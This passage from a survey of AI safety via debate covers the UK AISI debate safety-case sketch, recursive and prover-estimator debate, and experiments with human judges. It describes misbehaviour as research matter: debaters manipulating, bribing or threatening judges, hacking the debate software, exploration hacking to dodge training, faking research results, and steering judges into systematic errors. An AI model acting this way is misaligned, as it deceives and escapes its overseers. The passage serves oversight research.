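The problem would largely disappear if the debaters could make claims about all the hospitals at once. One debater might claim that six improved and name them. If the claim is false, the opponent can point to a hospital on the list that didn't improve, and the manager only has to check that one. The prime-counting debate works for the same reason. Alice has to commit to a count that Bob can challenge. Kovařík and Carey think commitments like these are critical to debate, but feature debate doesn't include them.

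### Attacks on the judge's mind

So far, the judge has been someone who might make mistakes but keeps trying to decide correctly. A sufficiently capable AI might instead use text alone to persuade a person to do something dangerous. OpenAI argues that a single short sentence probably can't do this, so if the debaters can only make short statements, an attack would take several, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attack.

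An opponent's warning about an attack helps only if the opponent has time to respond and the judge is still able to listen. An attack in the final statement leaves no time for a reply. Ending the debate at a random point would make such an attack harder to plan, but one debater would still speak last. A warning might have little effect on a judge who was already frightened or had come to trust the attacker. Kovařík and Carey note that a debater could use bribes or threats even if it couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believed it could.

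OpenAI hopes that developers would notice early attacks, for example because a debater suddenly started winning every time it spoke first. But this wouldn't help if the AI behaved well until its first successful attack put it beyond anyone's control, and OpenAI admits to some unease about this. Debate might be safe because the debaters stay honest throughout training, or because debate can correct a sudden large attack. If only the first is true, one serious lapse in honesty could be enough to make debate fail.

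Using a model to predict the human's verdict would expose fewer people to these attacks, though the debaters could then learn to exploit the model's errors. An AI might also attack the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. OpenAI suggests that the opponent could win by reporting the attack, but the opponent would have a reason to keep quiet if it also expected to win forever.

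Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting manipulation by testing whether a debate improves people's performance on exams like Armstrong's. They also suggest holding a second debate about whether one side is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be even harder to judge than the original question.

### From winning debates to a claim of honesty

Winning debates is therefore not enough to show that an AI is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out what else a developer would need to show. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers.

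They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent to do AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

The developer first has to show that training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible. It isn't enough that rewards have stopped rising, because the model might be exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards this way. One idea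 is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees. In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI's alignment team writes that it strongly expects them to require new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

The second requirement is that good play leads to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too large to run, that explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each path. The developer would have to show that this process mostly reaches the truth and that debate gives nearly the same results. This requires human judgements without large systematic errors, an accurate simulation of those judgements, and a protocol that prevents debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The protocol they had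 in mind works only on stable problems, where small changes in the probabilities involved don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, but for the same class of problems.

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. Later results by Lechner and colleagues give some reason for caution. In one of their examples, the errors were random, but each wrong verdict still caused at least 1.5 wrong answers on average.

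The third claim is that the model stays honest after training. It might behave differently on new kinds of tasks, or it might have been pretending to be honest during training. The developers would therefore keep using debate to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrain the model on the results. They would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them.

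Finally, the remaining errors must not be able to cause a disaster. The sketch applies only to low-stakes settings, in which $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Here $\rho$ is the most harm that one decision can do, and $k$ is the number of decisions the model makes before developers retrain it. If the model makes errors in 0.1% of its actions and takes 2,000 actions per run, it makes two errors per run on average, which may be acceptable if successful sabotage would take 20. But an average doesn't rule out a run with 20 errors, and a model that could coordinate between runs might spread the sabotage over several. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination.

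Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind. Even if all four claims held, a paper could contain only true statements and still mislead readers through what it emphasised, and debates about whether it was true might not catch this.

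## Breaking long arguments into steps a human can check

In the prime-counting debate, the judge settles a claim about an enormous range of numbers by checking one of them. Recursive debate tries to do the same with ordinary arguments. One debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater splits that one. They continue until they disagree about a step small enough for a human to check directly, and whoever is right about that step wins the debate. If every claim splits into ten, three rounds narrow a 1,000-step argument to a single step.

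*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one step, a call to a code library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A human can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

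### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried out debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. One debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Most questions came from a book of short but confusing physics problems. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

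The team first ran free-form debates judged by paid online workers, who tended to rush. The method was still unreliable with better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or answer with a new one, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. Some dishonest arguments used claims that were each true but divided the problem up misleadingly. The honest debater did worse when it had to spend its time attacking such an argument instead of presenting its own.

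The team therefore made the debates recursive. In each round, both debaters gave a short argument of two to four claims and objected to parts of the other's. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The rules did not specify who chose it, so the team let the dishonest debater choose, as a precaution.

This made it harder to change the subject, but it exposed a problem with ambiguity. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters and often involved concepts the judge didn't know. Suppose a debater claims that the bubble makes the ice "displace more water". If the opponent shows that this is false for a given weight of ice, the debater can say the claim was about a given volume.

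The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after it made the claim, and quote the answer to the judge. The copies can't communicate with each other or see how the debate continued, so a copy asked what "more" means has to choose a meaning without knowing which one will be convenient later. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which gives its opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. The judge spends no time on the exchange unless a debater quotes it.

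This rule works better with AI debaters than with people, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a model. With human debaters, the OpenAI team had to approximate it, for example by putting two people on each side. Cross-examination extends debate in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues wrote only that it seemed to help in practice. They mostly tested the rules on themselves and their own debaters, changing them whenever someone found a way to cheat. This is a good way to find cheats, but it doesn't show how often ordinary judges would be right.

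### When nobody can find the flaw

The next problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, was arguments too big for either debater to understand. Under the team's rules, the judge assumes an argument is correct if the opponent can't point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater can exploit this with a very long argument that contains a small mistake. The opponent, and perhaps everyone else, may know that the conclusion is false and so the argument must have a flaw, but nobody can find it.

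If one step in 1,000 is false and all the steps look equally plausible, ten random checks will find it only 1% of the time. A human judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. The judge also can't just accept an objection that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could make the same objection to any long, correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test can show that it isn't, without revealing its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find a false one he would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either.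 OpenAI's original theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The problem also arose in OpenAI's experiments without being designed in, which led Brown-Cohen and colleagues to think that training might drift towards it. One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the complete argument in a form that humans could judge. This removes the need to search for the flaw through a series of subclaims, but it loses much of the efficiency of recursion. For the program in the first example, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of code worked.

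### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, only has to state how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes/no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average when Bob's probability favours her answer.
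2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and the rules work out whether the original claim would then hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
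5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that one.
6. At the last subclaim, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow each round, so Alice's reward for catching Bob late in the debate outweighs her earlier losses.

In the earlier argument, one of the 1,000 steps is false and the conclusion needs every step to be true. Bob gives the conclusion a probability close to zero. He then gives each of Alice's ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, on the understanding that exactly one is false. Alice can't tell which one it is, so she can't profit from calling 90% too high or too low. Bob's probabilities are 99% in the next round and 99.9% in the last. He can do all this without finding the flaw, whereas in ordinary recursive debate he would have to pick the false subclaim three times in a row. If he guessed, he would succeed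 in one debate out of 1,000.

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob could use the same probabilities against an honest argument in which all 1,000 steps are true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on the last step, so Alice would have very little to catch him on. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend too delicately on each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of differing from the truth,

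$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. The paper's example of a more stable argument is the claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and ten of those would have to be wrong to produce a tie. If those ten were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. It would still be 4 with 600 studies.

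The theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate, which sets the number of rounds. If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is also a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can limit her average reward to

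$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Alice therefore does best by being right on nearly all questions. The second part holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments, so a lack of stability makes the method less useful without making it less safe. Bob will defeat some correct arguments, including ones that both debaters know are correct.

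Stability also affects how many debates training needs. At a depth of 3, getting a useful signal takes on the order of $4^3 = 64$ debates when $\rho$ is 4, and on the order of 1,000 when $\rho$ is 10, which is no better than guessing in ordinary recursive debate. This makes the protocol a poor fit for mathematical proofs, which usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use this protocol for fuzzier ones.

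The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. Bob's computation also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to use few subclaims per round and more rounds. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so developers couldn't run it. They would have to hope that ordinary training found something similar, and it might not, since Lechner and colleagues give examples of debaters that never learn to win.

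The first version of the theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The proof also makes a more basic assumption, that the human judgements in the last round are true.

### How little the human has to check

*Debate is efficient with your time* shows how far recursion could reduce the human's work if the debaters were perfect. It uses a simpler form of cross-examination than the OpenAI team did. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with $m$ steps, the judge reads at most

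$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. The first term is the location that Bob gives, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. With a million steps, that makes about 23 bits.

The paper defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read. Its main result is that every problem that debate can efficiently decide needs only on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, it gives a figure of about 20, however hard the problem is, but this is the lower limit mentioned earlier. By the formula above, a computation with a trillion steps would need 43 bits. That is still very few, and most of them only tell the judge where to find the one step that needs judging.

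This result assumes that Bob can always find the mistake, which obfuscated arguments prevent, and that the judge never errs. Because the judge checks only one step, a single error can reverse the outcome of the debate.

### Mistakes that people make reliably

Small steps are easier to check than long arguments, but people still misjudge them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

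*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates random noise from systematic error. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers will be right 97.2% of the time. But repeating the question won't correct a systematic error, such as the belief that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones.

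Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, it is crucial to look at how judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just at how they do on average. Suppose people judge 990 of the 1,000 steps in an argument correctly and reliably get the other ten wrong. On a randomly chosen step, they are right 99% of the time. But a debater defending a falsehood can build its argument so that the false step is one that people accept, and a debater attacking the truth can choose a true step that people reject. The judge's accuracy on the step that decides the debate could then be zero.

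Recursion makes this worse in one respect, because it gives the debaters many possible steps to end on. An honest opponent can explain the mistake, but the explanation has to convince the same judge. Warning judges about manipulation may not help much either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the others. The people who noticed it were no more accurate than the rest.

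Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it in their experiments, but they worry that such limits also stop a critic from explaining subtle errors. The OpenAI team's trouble with ambiguity suggests that very short statements can also help the dishonest side.

### Whether a jury would help

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest using a diverse jury instead of a single judge. The simplest argument for juries assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability

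$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With 11 such judges, the chance of a correct majority rises to 75.3%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no matter how many judges there are.

Most juries would be somewhere in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a standard statistical model of correlated votes, called the beta-binomial, to predict the accuracy of juries of AI judges. The same model gives these results for three judges who are each right 60% of the time:

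| Correlation between the judges' errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 62.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% |

On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of a MiniMax model. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Human judges may differ more from each other than AI models do, but people from similar backgrounds probably share many misconceptions.

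These averages leave out the debater's ability to choose where the debate ends. Suppose each of three judges is right 90% of the time, except on a few weak topics, where the figure is 20%. A debater who faces one judge and knows that judge's weak topics can steer towards them and bring accuracy down to 20%. If the three judges have different weak topics, the debater can exploit only one judge at a time, and the majority is still right 84.6% of the time. If they all have the same weak topics, the majority is right only 10.4% of the time, which is worse than a single judge's 20%.

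So having jurors who make different mistakes matters much more than having many jurors. Choosing them by age or nationality would help only if their mistakes differed too, and developers could find that out only by testing jurors on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues list four open questions about the proposal: whether jurors' confidence is calibrated, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether juries should mix humans with AIs. They found gains from voting among human judges in their own experiments, but the debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for claims that would fool a jury.

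### A guarantee that allows for human mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the human's error rate in its guarantee. Its method uses one AI instead of two debaters. The AI makes a claim, and a human accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

In its main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists all the requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.

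The guarantee needs two bounds for each round:

- $q$ is the highest probability that a check would pass a false claim if the human carried it out correctly. With ten requirements and at least one conflict, a random check finds a conflict at least 10% of the time, so $q$ is 0.9.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the human carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, every check that the human gets wrong passes. A false claim therefore passes each round with probability at most

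$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after each pass. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below $\delta$, the organiser waits until the score reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta$ = 5%. The paper proves that the chance stays below $\delta$ whatever strategy the AI uses, even if the AI adapts its answers during the conversation.

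Each additional check also gives the human another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI gives an adequate answer with probability at least $a$ in each round, a true claim that needs $k$ checks passes all of them with probability at least $(ac)^k$. The table assumes that the AI always answers adequately and that $\delta$ is 5%.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Human checks correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
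|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |

The last column is a minimum, since a human who makes a mistake may still pass a true claim. Even so, weak checks and a slightly careless human make the guarantee almost useless. Smaller steps can make people more reliable, but they help only if that gain outweighs the effect of the extra rounds. The method also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. With one flaw among 1,000 requirements, even a perfect checker would need 2,995 random draws, so checking the whole list would be quicker.

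The two bounds need different kinds of evidence. The organiser can calculate $q$ from the random draw or, in other tasks, get it from an exact checker or a randomised mathematical test. Choosing questions by instinct gives no such bound, because the AI's answers may direct attention away from the problem. The organiser can still follow up on suspicions if some checks remain random. If each check has a 50% chance of being a random draw from the ten requirements, $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

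The bound on human reliability is harder to establish. The paper leaves it to each application, and its simulations don't estimate it because they use an AI in place of the human. Developers could mix in checks with known answers and count the mistakes. If people made no mistakes in 300 such checks, that would support an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that later checks were similar. But $c$ has to hold whatever the AI answers, so the test answers would need to come from an AI that was trying to cause mistakes. A more capable AI might later cause mistakes that the first one couldn't.

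## Experiments with human judges of debate

A safety case built on debate needs evidence that people reach correct verdicts when both sides argue well. So far, researchers have tested only whether people who read a debate pick the right answer more often than people who get less help. In all the studies below, the researchers chose one true and one false answer to each question and assigned a debater to each answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The researchers did not train the debaters on human verdicts in any of these studies.

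### Arguments that added nothing to the evidence

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for answers the researchers had picked, and chose one to three short extracts from the story as evidence for each. They earned a bonus whenever a judge sided with them.

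The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time. Depending on the condition, they had the story alone, the story with both writers' extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the extracts but no arguments, so adding the arguments didn't help. When surveyed afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

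The two writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid freelancers to write rebuttals. This time there were 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes per decision and could decline to answer. The researchers first set the payments so that answering was worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% sure, then raised the threshold to 75%.

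| What judges saw besides the story | Sureness needed | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Extracts | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Reading the debate made no significant difference under either payment scheme. The judges' access to the story is a more likely reason than poor writing, since a sample of the arguments had an average rating above 7 out of 10. Judges were already right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments, and reading an argument left them less time to read the story. The experiment was a fair test of debate as a reading aid, but it provides little evidence about the case OpenAI had in mind, where the judge has no practical way to look up the answer.

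### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions but didn't let the judge see the story, a clear case of information asymmetry. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked their quotations as genuine, but each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question both sides and decide when to stop.

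The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others were members of the research team. The researchers used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems because they expected humans to argue and deceive better than the models of the time. For comparison, they ran the same protocols with GPT-4.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
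|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

The researchers scored judges on their stated probabilities as well as their accuracy. If a judge gave the right answer a probability $p$ and had chosen to continue $t$ times, the score was

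$$\log_2 p - 0.05t.$$

A judge who continued twice and finished 80% sure of the right answer scored −0.42, while one who declared 50-50 at the start scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so with a human consultant they would have done better, on average, to declare 50-50 at the start, even though they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for long sessions explains part of the low consultancy average, but the scoring rule also deducts heavily for confident mistakes, and judges made many of them in consultancies.

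Dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time. The most common reason for errors in consultancy, present in 52% of them, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant could quote accurately from the parts of the story that suited them and avoid the rest. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. Other reasons were that the consultant appealed to a mistaken intuition (24%) or that the judge missed a clear argument (20%).

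In debates, the opponent could supply the missing passage, and judges made different errors. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. More skilful debaters might fix the first problem and more patient judges the second, but the dishonest debaters would be more skilful too. The percentages are rough because each human condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts.

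GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the students. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. More recently, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI had overtaken skilled and highly motivated human persuaders. Student debaters can therefore no longer stand in for something stronger than current AI.

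The study has other weaknesses. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, with a somewhat different mix of participants. They also told judges the right answer after each session, which helps people learn to judge but wouldn't be possible on questions nobody can answer. And they didn't test showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, the condition that did best in the first study by Parrish and colleagues.

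### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden stories and verified quotations but had AI argue both sides and did more to make it persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy, which hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Consultants' arguments were written and chosen the same way. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with the same total word limit.

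The researchers selected the 21 human judges from 30 people for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. The baseline was 60% accuracy, from another batch of questions that judges answered without help. Some judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this didn't improve their accuracy. Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, the 65% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time.

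The errors closely resembled those in the earlier study. Judges couldn't extract the key evidence in 74% of the consultancy errors, and in another 14% they agreed with a wrong consultant who had offered nothing plausible. In debates, 67% of errors involved the honest side choosing quotations poorly.

The evidence for the title's claim, that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers, comes mainly from experiments with AI judges. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, its accuracy rose as debaters became better at winning, but fell as consultants became better at winning. Optimising for approval helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, even though the selection step did not use the correct answers.

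The evidence from human judges is weaker. Khan and colleagues ran an extra experiment with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and judges were less accurate after their debates. But these models differed from GPT-4 Turbo in many ways, including how well they used quotations. Across the batches with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92%, and the first batch did not select arguments for persuasiveness. People therefore judged more accurately when the debaters were better models, but it is unclear whether selecting the most persuasive arguments helped them.

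The two weaker models also produced very similar results with human judges, although AI judges had rated one far above the other. Khan and colleagues concluded that human and AI judges differ in what persuades them.

The gain depended heavily on the quotations. Of the 16 judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also tried removing parts of the debate for an AI judge, which did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and quotations, and best with quotations alone. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with people. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from having two opponents choose the evidence, while their arguments help little or even make the judge do worse. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

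### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people can have strong opinions, unlike a story they have never read. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, over three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had given them. The judges could ask questions. In total, the judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

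| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's summary emphasises a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges and only 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures compare final accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the figures differ because mainstream judges did so badly with a consultant.

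By the paper's counts, mainstream judges in the end agreed with a wrong consultant 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptics. Both groups usually agreed with a correct one (86% for mainstream judges and 82% for sceptics). When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge who had started with the right answer, only 39.5% of these judges still held it at the end. Perhaps people who trust scientific authority are also more willing to trust an AI that cites papers, though a statistical test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive.

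Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone with no information who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

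Judges in this study didn't have the debaters' sources, but they could draw on what they already knew about the pandemic, which reduced the information asymmetry. Each person judged several claims on the same subject, so something learned in one session might have affected the next. Judges wrote a justification for each final verdict, but nobody tested them on anything beyond the claim under debate.

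They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. Given participants' demographic details and beliefs to imitate, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew this profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a profile it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Knowing the judge's beliefs gave the dishonest debater no obvious advantage, but these debaters hadn't been trained to use that knowledge.

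### A debate with nothing to look up

Carro and colleagues did not use a hidden text. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debaters' advantage was their greater knowledge of these topics. There was no tool for verifying quotations, and participants were instructed not to look anything up.

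Each participant first chose between two general statements about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The researchers used these choices to balance the groups, so that about half the people in each started with the wrong general belief. Participants then answered a specific question, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered again. Each person judged only one session, so earlier sessions could not affect their judgment.

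| Condition | People | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Carro and colleagues give a total of 507 people, although these conditions add up to 493.

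The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four went the other way. Because this group happened to start well below 50%, accuracy would have risen somewhat even if people had switched at random, but only 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would then have been towards the right answer. The debate itself therefore probably helped people choose correctly.

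The 16-point gain is likely an overestimate. People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before discussing anything. Their accuracy rose by 11 points and 4 points, and neither gain was significant. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about 10 points, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 16, is a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate.

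Consultancy changed more people's answers than debate did, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 34 switched answers, 16 towards the truth and 18 away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than after a debate. The comparison between protocols is imprecise because so few people questioned a consultant. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher in the combined debate groups than with a consultant, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

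People who had started with the wrong general belief got most of the benefit in the main debate condition. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, but they had less room to improve.

The researchers required each debater to stay consistent with a general stance, to stop the two from converging on the same position in different words. This rule may have made debates easier for the honest side. In a debate about US policy on supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Without the rule, the dishonest debater would probably have conceded that Concorde flew and lied about something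 smaller.

The questions were also fairly simple and didn't require the long chains of reasoning in which obfuscated arguments arise. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources and didn't have experts check them.

### Whether anyone understood more

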